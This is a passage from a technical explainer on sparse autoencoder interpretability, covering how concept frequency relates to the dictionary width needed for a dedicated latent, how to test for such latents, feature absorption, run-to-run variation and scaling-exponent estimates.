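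There is also no obvious way to convert a count of relevant passages into occurrences per token. Suppose one in 10,000 passages is about deception, and each passage is 128 tokens long. If each relevant passage counts as one occurrence, the frequency is about 780 per billion tokens. If every token in those passages counts, it is 100,000 per billion. The choice changes the required number of alive latents by a factor of 128, and Anthropic's results for named concepts are not enough to determine which is right. The minimum score for counting a passage as relevant also affects the frequency, since a passage that scores 6 for deception might be a good example of it.

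When people have labelled the data, a researcher can count the labels. The photographs in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* have labels for attributes such as the colour of a bird's underparts. Some of these labels are wrong, and a few mistakes can substantially change the count for a rare attribute.

### How many sightings are enough

Even a perfect search leaves some uncertainty if the concept turns up only a few times. When sightings are independent, a count of k has a standard error of about √k, so the relative error is about

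$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{k} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The table shows how much text this implies for a concept at the threshold of Anthropic's largest dictionary and for one that occurs once per billion tokens.

| Sightings | Relative error | Text needed at 85 per billion | Text needed at 1 per billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 120 million tokens | 10 billion tokens |
| 100 | 10% | 1.2 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens |
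| 1,000 | 3% | 12 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens |

In an example from infini-gram's *Python Package*, "natural language processing" occurs 76 times in the Pile's validation set of 394 million tokens. That is 193 occurrences per billion tokens with a relative error of 11%, so the 95% confidence interval is about 150 to 236.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because mentions come in clusters. A paper on natural language processing is likely to use the phrase several times. If the 76 mentions came from only 20 documents, the relative error would be at least 1/√20, or 22%. Counting the documents as well as the mentions is a quick way to check for clustering.

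A count of zero still puts an upper limit on frequency. If the phrase had not appeared in the validation set, its frequency would probably be below 3 divided by 394 million, or about 8 per billion tokens. This is the usual 95% limit for independent events, and it would be higher if occurrences were clustered.

Sampling error is negligible for common names. It is less than 0.1% for "University of Washington", with 2.3 million occurrences, while the choice of corpus or the meaning of the phrase could easily shift the estimate by 10% or more. For common concepts, reading a sample of the matches is therefore more useful than searching more text, which helps with rare concepts.

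## Deciding whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept

Whether a dictionary is judged to have a latent for a concept depends heavily on the test. Templeton and colleagues relied on descriptions of the five most active latents. This test is quick enough to use on hundreds of names, but a latent can pass it and still miss most mentions of the concept or fire mainly on other things.

### Specificity and sensitivity

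Anthropic gave names to these two qualities in July 2024. A latent's specificity is the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. Its sensitivity is the probability that the latent fires when the concept is present. Machine learning researchers usually call them precision and recall, and often combine them into a score from 0 to 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}$$

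The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is low. A latent that fires only on the concept, but on just one in ten of its mentions, has an F1 of 0.18.

In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. For rare concepts, this can differ greatly from specificity in Anthropic's sense. Suppose a concept occurs 85 times per billion tokens, and a latent fires on every mention and also on one in a million other tokens. Its specificity is 99.9999% in the medical sense but only 8% in Anthropic's, because the latent fires about 1,000 times on other things for every 85 mentions. On a test set made up half of mentions and half of random text, this latent would look almost perfect. Specificity therefore has to be measured on ordinary text, where the concept occurs at its natural rate.

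### A test, step by step

The London borough of Croydon can serve as the example.

1. Write down what counts as the concept. Does a passage about Purley, a district of Croydon, count? Does a passage about the Croydon in Melbourne?
2. Collect a few hundred passages about Croydon on varied subjects, from text like the SAE's training data. Add near misses, such as passages about the neighbouring boroughs of Bromley and Sutton. Set half of the passages aside.
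3. Run the other half through the model and the SAE. List the latents that fire most strongly on Croydon passages and those whose firing best separates them from the near misses. When comparing strengths, multiply each latent's activation by the length of its direction, since training can trade one for the other.
4. Have a language model describe each candidate from texts on which it fires, weak firings included, without revealing which concept is under test.
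5. Measure specificity by running the SAE on ordinary text and reading a random sample of the places where the candidate fires.
6. Measure sensitivity on the passages set aside in step 2.
7. Train a simple classifier on the model's own activations for the same passages. If the classifier fails too, the model may not represent the concept clearly, and a wider dictionary may not help.

For rare concepts, step 5 can require more than a billion tokens to find 100 firings. Steps 5 and 6 also need a rule for what counts as firing. The simplest rule is to count any activation above zero. A higher cut-off usually raises specificity and lowers sensitivity.

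Even with all these measurements, whether a dictionary has a latent for a concept depends on the criterion. Suppose a body of text contains 1,000 passages about Croydon. Latent A fires on 900 of them and on 8,100 passages about other parts of south London. Latent B fires on 300 of the Croydon passages, all about its trains and trams, and on 15 passages that aren't about Croydon. Latent C fires on 250 Croydon passages that B doesn't fire on, all about the council, and on 25 that aren't about Croydon.

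| Criterion | Best candidate | Specificity | Sensitivity | Does the dictionary have a latent for Croydon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The description names Croydon or a part of it | B | 95% | 30% | Yes |
| The latent fires on at least half of the Croydon passages | A | 10% | 90% | Yes |
| One latent has at least 90% specificity and 50% sensitivity | None | | | No |
| As above, but several latents may share the work | B or C | 93% | 55% | Yes |

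Anthropic's frequency threshold applies to the criterion in the top row. Monitoring a concept with a single latent requires a stricter criterion, closer to the third row, and fewer latents are likely to meet it at any given concept frequency. The frequency threshold for that criterion must be higher than Anthropic's, but how much higher cannot be determined from the published curve.

### Misleading searches and descriptions

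Nearly 300 latents can be active on a token in Anthropic's dictionaries, so the top five are a small selection. A Croydon latent could come sixth, behind latents for English place names, railway stations or the style of the prompt. Checking the top 50 latents on several prompts would catch it, but would also give the rater ten times as many descriptions and so more chances to accept a doubtful one. The cut-off has to be the same for every dictionary in a comparison.

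Descriptions cause a different problem, because they are usually based on the texts or images that activate a latent most strongly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, the best match for "sports ball" in one SAE was a latent whose four top-activating images were all related to tennis, and one of them showed no ball. The latent seems to represent tennis, though a generous rater could label it a ball latent.

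A description can pass a test on new examples and still be wrong. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked for latents that detect a word's first letter in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. For each letter, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A rule describing when it fired scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. Across 36 SAEs, only 5% of these latents came close to matching their letter. Most responded to something broader, more like "this letter near the start".

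### How often latents miss their concept

Templeton and colleagues had already checked the specificity of four latents they described at length, for the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Anthropic's later study measured their sensitivity, using the passages that Claude had rated for relevance. A latent counted as detecting the concept if it fired on any of a passage's 128 tokens. The study had too few passages about the bridge, so it could report sensitivity for only the other three latents.

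All three latents failed to fire on most passages where their concept was present, even where Claude rated it highly relevant. The brain sciences latent did not fire on the passage about nerve fibres and scar tissue, which Claude gave a 10. The tourist attractions latent did not fire on a description of Angkor Wat, and the transit latent did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnelling.

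The researchers then ranked every latent by how many of the passages rated 9 or 10 it fired on. The three latents ranked between the top 0.1% and the top 10%. In a dictionary of a million latents, roughly 1,000 to 100,000 others would be more sensitive, but few of those would be better detectors. The most sensitive latent for brain sciences seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on people, and the researchers could not interpret the most sensitive one for transit. For tourist attractions, there was a better latent, one for the history of such places, which fired on every passage rated 9 or 10.

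A latent can have high sensitivity by chance when it only needs to fire on one token in a 128-token passage. A latent that fires at random on 1% of tokens would fire in 72% of passages. A sensitivity figure therefore means little without the share of passages lacking the concept in which the latent also fires.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the cities and chemical elements on which the frequency relation is based. Writers can discuss a broad subject like neuroscience in many ways, while nearly every passage about ytterbium contains the word, so a latent for ytterbium may well miss fewer relevant passages. The Golden Gate Bridge would have been the useful case to test, and searching for its name could supply the passages that random sampling did not. At 85 mentions per billion tokens, 2.4 billion tokens would yield about 200 mentions, enough to measure a sensitivity of 60% to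 within about 7 percentage points. The measured sensitivity would probably be too high, because the sample would leave out passages that allude to the bridge without naming it.

### Feature absorption

A general latent can have low sensitivity because a more specific latent activates in its place on some inputs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) called this feature absorption and traced it to the sparsity penalty.

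Suppose every mention of Croydon also activates a feature for London, and the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. If separate latents represent them, each at strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. The SAE can instead point its Croydon latent along the sum of the two directions, which has length √2, and leave the London latent off. The reconstruction is identical and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a London latent that fires on every part of London except Croydon.

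Chanin and colleagues first produced this effect in artificial data with four features. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. They then made one feature occur only alongside a more common one. The common feature's latent stopped firing whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed in a mixture of the two features' directions.

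The researchers tested latents for first letters in Gemma-2-2B, where the correct answer is always known. One SAE had a latent for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, that did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Compared with the S latent, its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the direction for S, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount in that direction. Switching off the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's tendency to name S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the S component from this latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The SAE had kept the first-letter information in the "short" latent, where a test of the S latent alone would miss it.

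Absorption occurred in every SAE tested and was more common in wider and sparser ones. First-letter latents tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active latents per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many.

A test with one prompt is especially likely to miss a latent. A researcher who tried only "short" would wrongly conclude that this SAE has no latent for words starting with S. Measuring sensitivity separately for each type of case exposes gaps that an overall average can hide. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) did this with SAEs trained on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the latent for words beginning with "a" fired on all the test cases beginning "ah" but on only 24% of those beginning "ab". Another latent fired on 87% of the "ab" cases.

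Chanin and colleagues doubted that adjusting an SAE's size or sparsity could solve the problem. Peng and colleagues are more hopeful. Their medium-sized SAEs lost the "a" latent, but this stopped happening when they let the smaller SAEs use as many latents at once as the largest ones. The two groups studied different models, so both could be right.

Zhang and colleagues question whether the specific latents are special cases of the general one. In one SAE, the latent for S missed 682 tokens that begin with S, and a latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of these instead. But the "st" latent also fired on "estanding", which does not start with S. Nearly all the latents that fired in place of a letter's latent overlapped with it in this way, and about half the tokens they fired on did not begin with the letter. The SAE kept only the k strongest latents, and the S latent had usually responded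 to the missed tokens but ranked too low to be kept. In such an SAE, reading the scores before this selection may recover some of the missed cases.

Through absorption, a latent for a rare concept can take cases from a broader latent or lose cases to a narrower one. A Croydon latent is more likely to take cases from a London latent than to lose its own, so the test for Croydon could succeed while the test for London gets worse. But the Croydon latent could still lose passages about trains to a latent for East Croydon station.

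### Concepts shared among several latents

A dictionary can also split a concept across latents without absorption. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a small "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Only the two together are a good test for the letter. To detect such cases, they trained a classifier on the best latent, then on the best two, and so on. If an extra latent raised the F1 by more than 0.03, they counted it as part of the concept.

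The two "l" latents cover different cases, so the concept is present if *either* fires. Latents can also work by exclusion, where the concept is present only if *all* of them fire. Zhang and colleagues tested this second kind of group on 15 concepts: ten image classes, such as tench (a fish) and chain saws, and the five levels of star rating in customer reviews. In SAEs that use ReLU, 13 of the 15 concepts scored best with more than one latent. In one SAE, the F1 score for tench rose from 0.45 with a single latent to 0.77 with five.

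They explain this by the geometry of a ReLU latent, which divides the space of activations with one flat boundary and fires on everything to one side. One latent is enough for a concept at the edge of the data. A concept surrounded by others needs several latents, because each boundary can cut away only some of the surrounding concepts.

Single latents can still be useful despite the figure of 13 out of 15. When Zhang and colleagues included SAEs that keep only the k strongest latents, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single latent of that type. In these SAEs, whether a latent fires also depends on how strongly the others activate, so one latent can have a more complicated boundary. The comparison also favours groups, because a single latent had to match or beat groups of every size up to 20. None of the 15 concepts was rare. For the frequency relation, it makes sense to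 report results for both the best single latent and the best small group, and to compare only SAEs of the same type.

### Tests against labelled concepts

Researchers can use labels to search for a concept's latents without relying on descriptions of the latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* does this for images, with labels for 312 attributes of birds and 80 kinds of everyday object. The method picks the latent whose firing best matches the labels, sets aside the images on which it fires, and looks for a second latent to cover the remaining labelled images. It stops when another latent no longer improves the F1 score or, in most of the experiments, once it has three latents. These small groups consistently scored higher than single latents but well below a classifier that read the image model's activations directly, so the activations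 contained information about the attributes that the latents did not isolate.

The researchers ran the same test on an SAE with random, untrained weights. Its score was above zero and rose steadily as they increased the dictionary from 128 to 4,096 latents, because having more latents to choose from produces more accidental matches. The researchers therefore subtracted the untrained score from the trained one at each size. Without this step, accidental matches could be mistaken for an improvement from using a larger dictionary.

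The danger is greater for rare concepts in very wide dictionaries. Suppose there are only five passages about a concept, and each latent fires by chance on 0.3% of passages. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, probably none would fire on two or more of the five. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, which has about 12 million alive latents, around 1,000 would fire on two or more, and about three would fire on three or more. Choosing a latent on some examples and scoring it on others removes most of the effect of such chance matches. Peng and colleagues chose both the latent and its cut-off on training data and reported the F1 on separate test data.

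Besides matching by accident, a latent may follow something that usually accompanies the concept. To check, the bird and object study used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differed in one respect, such as a plain or a spotted breast, or a street with and without a car. A matched latent's activation should change when the attribute changes. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero on this test. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better but responded less reliably to the edits. Researchers could run a similar test on text by replacing "Croydon" with "Bromley" in otherwise identical sentences.

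The failure on purple underparts shows what a missing latent looks like in such a test. The method still returned a best match, but none of the four images that activated it most strongly showed a bird with purple underparts. Rarity is a plausible cause, but the example comes from a single SAE with 256 latents, and the researchers did not check whether adding purple birds would have produced a latent. Other failures had different causes. For orange upperparts, the matched latents activated on orange birds, but several of these were orange on their undersides, so the SAE seems to have learned the colour without its position.

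### Different training runs, different latents

SAE training starts from random weights, and two runs on the same data can end with different latents. Peng and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose (2025) for this finding, and *Position* mentions a case where only 30% of latents overlapped between runs.

*Position* also reports a more encouraging experiment on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The researchers trained SAEs with 16,384 latents from different random starts and paired each latent in one run with a latent in another. For their best type of SAE, the average similarity between paired latents' directions was about 0.80, where 1 means identical. They had chosen the training settings that gave the most agreement, so other SAEs may agree less. Agreement depended strongly on how often a latent fired.

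| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

To interpret these similarity values, the researchers had a language model describe both latents in a pair and rate the descriptions' similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with a similarity above 0.58 received an average rating of 8.3. The average rating was 4.1 for pairs between 0.34 and 0.58, the range that contains the average similarity for the rarest latents.

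For a dictionary of this size, one divided by the number of latents is 61 per million tokens, so agreement was weakest among latents that fire less often than that. The comparison is loose because a latent's firing rate is not the same as its concept's frequency, but it suggests that chance matters most for concepts near or below the threshold.

Runs can have low agreement even when all of them capture a concept. *Position* describes an experiment on artificial data in which SAEs had twice as many latents as there were true features. Each run had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the runs' agreement with one another was only 0.77. Because there were extra latents, several could match the same feature about equally well, and different runs settled on different ones. The test for a concept should therefore be done separately on each run, since looking only for a copy of the first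 run's latent could miss another that captures the concept about as well.

Repeating the test also shows what a 50% chance of having a latent means. If there are 20 concepts at Anthropic's threshold frequency, each might get a latent in about half of all training runs, or ten might always get one because of some property they have while the other ten never do. Templeton and colleagues reported on one dictionary of each size, and their curve fits both possibilities. Training a second dictionary of the same size would raise the chance of finding a given concept from 50% to 75% in the first case, but wouldn't help in the second.

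For this reason, a study of how concept frequency relates to dictionary size should train several SAEs at each size and record the share of runs in which each concept has a latent. With four runs, the standard error of that share can be as large as 25 percentage points for any one concept, but four runs are enough to show whether the same concepts repeatedly lack a latent. Researchers who have only one published SAE can still apply the whole test, but near the threshold they should treat a missing latent as the result of a single training run, which another run might not reproduce.

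## Calculating the width that a rarer concept needs

Templeton and colleagues project that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs about a billion alive latents. This assumes that the threshold frequency stays near 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents, well beyond the size of their largest dictionary. Such a concept is about 85 times rarer than one at that dictionary's threshold, so the projection is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Like the threshold, it is based on a 50% chance that the dictionary has a latent for the concept.

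### From alive latents to width, text and compute

An SAE's designer chooses the total number of latents, W, and some of them will die. If f is the concept's frequency per token and d is the share of latents that end up dead, then

$$W \approx \frac{1}{f\,(1-d)}$$

If a concept occurs once per billion tokens and 65% of latents are dead, as in Anthropic's largest dictionary, the required width W is about 2.9 billion latents. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, both with the same number of dimensions as an activation. If activations have 10,000 dimensions, the dictionary would have about 57 trillion parameters.

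The share of dead latents is hard to predict. It rose from 2% to 35% to 65% across Anthropic's three dictionaries, so the number of alive latents grew roughly as W^0.7. If that trend continued, a billion alive latents would require about 19 billion in total, 95% of them dead.

Better training can keep many latents from dying, since only 7% of the 16 million latents in OpenAI's dictionary were dead. But a low share in one setting doesn't guarantee a low share in another. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training in its setup at the time. In the Sonnet dictionaries it published a month later, up to 65% were dead.

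A wider dictionary probably also needs more training text. Templeton and colleagues reason that if a feature has to occur a fixed number of times for an SAE to learn it, training text should grow in proportion to the number of latents. A concept at the threshold occurs about T/N times in T tokens of text, so T has to grow as fast as N to keep that number constant. Gao and colleagues trained a 16-million-latent dictionary on 40 billion tokens, or about 2,500 tokens per latent. At the same ratio, a billion latents would need 2.5 trillion tokens.

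Training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, and each step uses a fixed amount of text. If the number of latents and the amount of text both grow in proportion to N, compute grows as N². The table compares a dictionary of a billion alive latents with Anthropic's largest, under three assumptions about dead latents.

| Dead share in the new dictionary | Total latents | Training text | Compute |
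|---|---|---|---|
| 7%, as in OpenAI's dictionary | 1.1 billion | 85 times as much | 2,700 times as much |
| 65%, as in Anthropic's largest | 2.9 billion | 85 times as much | 7,300 times as much |
| 95%, if Anthropic's trend continued | 19 billion | 85 times as much | 48,000 times as much |

A designer who cared only about the training loss would use less text than this. Templeton and colleagues found that, to get the lowest loss from a given amount of compute, the number of latents should grow somewhat faster than the number of training steps. If the number of steps grew as the number of latents to the power of 0.8, a dictionary with 85 times as many alive latents would get only 35 times as much text. A concept at the new threshold would then appear 2.4 times less often during training than one at the old threshold did. Learning any one such concept would barely change the loss.

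### Where a threshold near 1/N could come from

Whether the threshold keeps falling as 1/N depends on what causes it. Michaud and colleagues offer one explanation with an allocation model they adapted from *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which describes how a neural network of limited size might divide its capacity among the parts of a task.

Suppose feature i occurs on a fraction pᵢ of tokens and the SAE spends nᵢ latents on it. Let Lᵢ(nᵢ) be the average loss that the feature causes when it occurs. The SAE's total loss is then

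$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

The loss splits into separate terms because the model assumes perpendicular features, whose squared errors simply add up by Pythagoras's theorem.

In the on-off case, where a feature is either absent or present at full strength, the first latent for feature i reduces the loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), and a second latent reduces it no further. The SAE therefore does best with one latent for each of the N most common features, and the threshold is the frequency of the N-th most common feature.

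How fast the threshold falls as N grows depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. Templeton and colleagues give the example that the millionth feature would be ten times rarer than the hundred-thousandth. More generally, frequency may fall as a power of rank:

$$p_i = C\,i^{-s}$$

Zipf's law is the case s = 1. Setting i = N gives the threshold frequency, and solving for N gives the number of alive latents that a concept of frequency f needs:

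$$f^* = C\,N^{-s}, \qquad N = \left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{1/s}$$

The required number of latents therefore grows as f to the power of −1/s. When s is smaller, rare concepts need more latents, because many other features lie between them and the common ones. The table applies this to Anthropic's dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues multiplied frequency by the number of alive latents, and the last column gives the gap that this would have left between the frequency curves of the smallest and largest dictionaries.

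| s | Increase in N for a concept 100 times rarer | N for one occurrence per billion tokens | Gap between the rescaled curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 500 times | 4.8 billion | a factor of 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 170 times | 1.6 billion | a factor of 1.3 |
| 1 | 100 times | 1.0 billion | none |
| 1.1 | 66 times | 0.7 billion | a factor of 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 22 times | 0.2 billion | a factor of 3.4 |

The measured curves nearly coincided. If this simple model is right, s = 1.5 is unlikely, and s = 0.74 would probably have left a visible gap too. Values from 0.9 to 1.1 are harder to rule out, and they imply that a one-in-a-billion concept needs between 0.7 and 1.6 billion alive latents.

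The model explains how fast the threshold falls better than where it lies. Under Zipf's law, the threshold equals 1/N only if C is 1, which would mean the most common feature is present on every token. That is possible, because a token can have many features at once. But Templeton and colleagues counted names, which only roughly indicates how often a feature is present, so the closeness to 1/N may be partly coincidence.

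### Estimates of the exponent

Other ways of estimating s give conflicting answers. Michaud and colleagues ranked latents by how often they fire in each of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's published collection for its Gemma 2 models. They plotted frequency against rank on logarithmic axes, where the slope of a power law is its exponent. Between the 100th and the 10,000th latent, the slope was −0.74 in the SAE with about 16,000 latents and −0.57 in the one with about 32,000.

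Michaud and colleagues conclude that α is between about 0.5 and 0.7, but this appears to be a mistake. They define α by making frequency proportional to i^−(1 + α), so s equals 1 + α and the slope should be −(1 + α). The measured slopes therefore give an s between 0.57 and 0.74 and an α between −0.43 and −0.26, whereas their values of α imply an s of 1.5 to 1.7. In projections, a concept 100 times rarer needs at most 22 times as many latents if s is at least 1.5, but at least 500 times as many if s is 0.74 or less.

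Even the corrected values are a poor basis for a projection, because they measure how often latents fire rather than how often features occur. Michaud and colleagues warn that feature absorption and latents for combinations of features could distort the relation between these two frequencies.

They also suggest a second, "highly speculative" estimate. If a language model's abilities grow feature by feature, the rate at which its loss falls with size should give α. Published rates of 0.07 and 0.34 would make s 1.07 and 1.34, so a concept 100 times rarer would need 74 or 31 times as many latents, respectively. Brill's theory, which models the data as randomly formed clusters that each need their own behaviour from the network, gives a higher value of s. For high-dimensional data at the point where one cluster is about to dominate, the cluster sizes give s = 2, so a cluster 100 times rarer would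 need ten times the capacity.

These estimates range from 0.57 to 2 and use different proxies for feature frequency. Anthropic's frequency curve is better for projecting width because it measures the threshold directly, although it covers only a narrow range of N.

### Why the cut-off is gradual

Differences in strength between equally common features could turn the model's sharp cut-off into the S-shaped curve that Templeton and colleagues measured.

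Suppose a feature has strength a when it is present. Without a latent, it adds a² to the loss. With one, the lowest loss comes from activating the latent slightly too weakly, at a − λ/2, just as the red latent in the colour example did best at 0.9 instead of 1. The average saving per token is then

$$p\left(a-\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2$$

The SAE's loss is lowest when its latents go to the features with the largest savings, so a strong feature can get a latent at a lower frequency than a weak one. Suppose λ = 0.2 and a feature of strength 1 must occur 100 times per billion tokens to get a latent. In the same dictionary, a feature of strength 1.5 needs only 41 occurrences per billion, while one of strength 0.7 needs 225. Among concepts that occur 100 times per billion tokens, only those with a strength of at least 1 would have latents.

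The share of concepts with a latent then rises gradually with frequency. If the logarithm of the saving per occurrence has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability that a concept has a latent is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln (f/f^*)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve. Suppose the saving for about two-thirds of concepts is within a factor of 2.25 of the median. A concept then has a 20% chance of a latent at half the threshold frequency, 80% at double and 96% at four times. The curve keeps its shape as the dictionary grows if strength varies equally among rare and common concepts, and the threshold still falls as N to the power of −s. These percentages only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has published the spread of strengths in Sonnet.

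This version of the model also implies that a feature with strength below λ/2 never gets a latent, however wide the dictionary is, because the latent would add more to the penalty than it would remove from the error. Anthropic set λ to 5, which makes this limit 2.5, and scaled the activations so that their average squared length equalled their number of dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, a typical activation would have a length of about 100, so the limit would exclude only very weak features.

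### When common features take most of the latents

The on-off model fails if an SAE can keep lowering its loss by covering one multi-dimensional feature with many latents, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling. An SAE might tile the days of the week, for example, because their representations in GPT-2 form a ring.

To model it, they suppose that the loss on every feature falls as a power of the number of latents spent on it:

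$$L(n) = n^{-\beta}$$

When β is large, a few latents remove most of the loss. When it is small, the loss falls so slowly that there is always some use for another latent. At the best allocation, one more latent must save the same amount wherever the SAE spends it, or moving a latent would lower the total. The saving on feature i is about βpᵢnᵢ to the power of −(1 + β) for the nᵢ part, and making this equal for all features gives

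$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

The last feature to get a latent is the one where nᵢ falls to about 1. The number of features up to that point, D, depends on which of the two exponents is larger:

$$D(N) \propto \begin{cases} N & \text{if } \alpha < \beta \\ N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} & \text{if } \alpha > \beta \end{cases}$$

If α is smaller than β, doubling the number of latents doubles the number of features found, as in the on-off model. If α is larger, tiling dominates. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features found only fivefold.

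In the simulation where 100 million latents found only 3 million features, 97% of the latents went to a single common feature, the only one that allowed tiling. Michaud and colleagues set α to 0.5, and setting β to 0.05 reproduces their result. Relative to the most common feature's frequency, adding one more latent to that feature reduces the loss by 0.05 × (10⁸)^(−1.05), or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A latent for the feature of rank D reduces it by D^(−1.5). The two reductions are equal when D is about 2.9 million, so rarer features get no latents.

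Michaud and colleagues do not calculate how the threshold frequency changes when tiling takes over, but it follows from their formulas. The threshold is the frequency of the feature of rank D:

$$f^* \propto D^{-(1+\alpha)} \propto \left(N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}\right)^{-(1+\alpha)} = N^{-(1+\beta)}$$

The exponent α cancels out. If β is 0.05, the threshold falls as N to the power of −1.05, almost the same as 1/N. Between Anthropic's smallest and largest dictionaries, this difference would separate the rescaled curves by only 13%. A threshold near 1/N is therefore compatible with both a dictionary in which nearly every latent has its own feature and one in which common features use up most of the latents.

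The distinction hardly affects the width needed for one named concept. Extrapolating from Anthropic's largest dictionary with an exponent of −1.05, a one-in-a-billion concept would need about 0.8 billion alive latents instead of 1 billion. But the distinction matters a lot to anyone who wants a full inventory of a model's features, because most of those latents could describe a few common features.

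A shortage of training text could also produce the same threshold. Brill considers a learner with unlimited capacity but a limited number of training examples. It cannot learn a cluster that never appears in those examples, so the frequency threshold is about one divided by the number of examples. If an SAE must encounter a concept m times to learn it and trains on T tokens of text, the threshold would be m/T. If T grows in proportion to N, the threshold falls as 1/N regardless of how feature frequencies are distributed. Adding latents without adding text would then not lower the threshold.

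Researchers could test this with SAEs that differ in width but not in training text. Leask and colleagues trained such SAEs on GPT-2 Small at eight widths, from 768 to 98,304 latents, using 300 million tokens for each. If no latents died in the widest SAE, a concept with a frequency of 1/N would appear about 3,000 times during its training. If the threshold fell as 1/N across these SAEs, a shortage of text could not explain the drop.

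### Whether real SAEs tile common features

The best argument against widespread tiling is that real features seem to vary in strength. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points spread over hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre. On some of the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents, and spheres with six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05. When they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling after about two latents per dimension. The SAEs had probably learned one latent for each direction along each axis, which is enough to describe any point. Because distance from the centre corresponds to a feature's strength, Michaud and colleagues consider the second experiment more realistic.

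The error in α also changes the prediction here. With α between 0.5 and 0.7 and β near 0.05, the model predicts that tiling takes over. The corrected values of α are negative, which puts them below any possible β, so the number of features found should keep pace with the number of latents. This is only weakly reassuring, because latents that tile a common feature share its occurrences. They would therefore fire at similar rates and make the slope look shallower than that of the true distribution of features.

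If thousands of latents covered one feature with few dimensions, many would point in almost the same direction. Michaud and colleagues looked for such near-duplicates in Gemma Scope and found few. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour, where 1 means the same direction. They examined these latents in one SAE with a width of about 262,000, and the nearest neighbour was always dead. Near-duplicates were more common in an SAE trained on Inception-v1, an image model, but some of those could be plain copies, which that SAE's sparsity penalty does little to discourage.

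### Where the extra latents go

Comparing dictionaries of different widths shows more directly what extra latents do. Some of them come from feature splitting. Anthropic's three Sonnet dictionaries have one, two and eleven latents for San Francisco, while the number of alive latents grew in the ratio 1 to 2.7 to 11.4, so San Francisco took up about the same share of the largest dictionary as of the smallest. The two larger dictionaries also gained latents for a new topic, earthquakes, which they would have had no room for if every existing topic had grown this way.

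A latent that splits off from a broader one can also capture a new concept. The largest dictionary has latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, both places in San Francisco. Someone who wants a dedicated latent for Alcatraz can use it whether or not it split off from a broader latent. Anthropic's N also counts every alive latent, including those that only refine a common concept, so projections from it already allow for splitting, provided that splitting takes a similar share of latents in much wider dictionaries.

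Bussmann and Leask measured this share on GPT-2 in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*. They compared an SAE of 1,536 latents with one of 768 and counted a latent in the larger SAE as new if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller one was at most 0.7. They found 657 new latents, or 43%, although the post's introduction puts the share at 35%. One new latent fired on the phrase "make sure", and its highest similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE was 0.35. If the other 879 latents covered everything that the smaller SAE's 768 did, only 111 of the 768 additional latents were finer versions of old ones.

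The researchers checked the rule by adding each of the wider SAE's latents to the smaller SAE and measuring the reconstruction error. The error fell for 628 of the 657 latents that the rule classed as new. It also fell for 281 of the others, which suggests that some latents classed as old also carried new information. In total, 59% of the wider SAE's latents reduced the error. Adding all 657 new latents together cut it by almost 10%, about half of the improvement from doubling the width.

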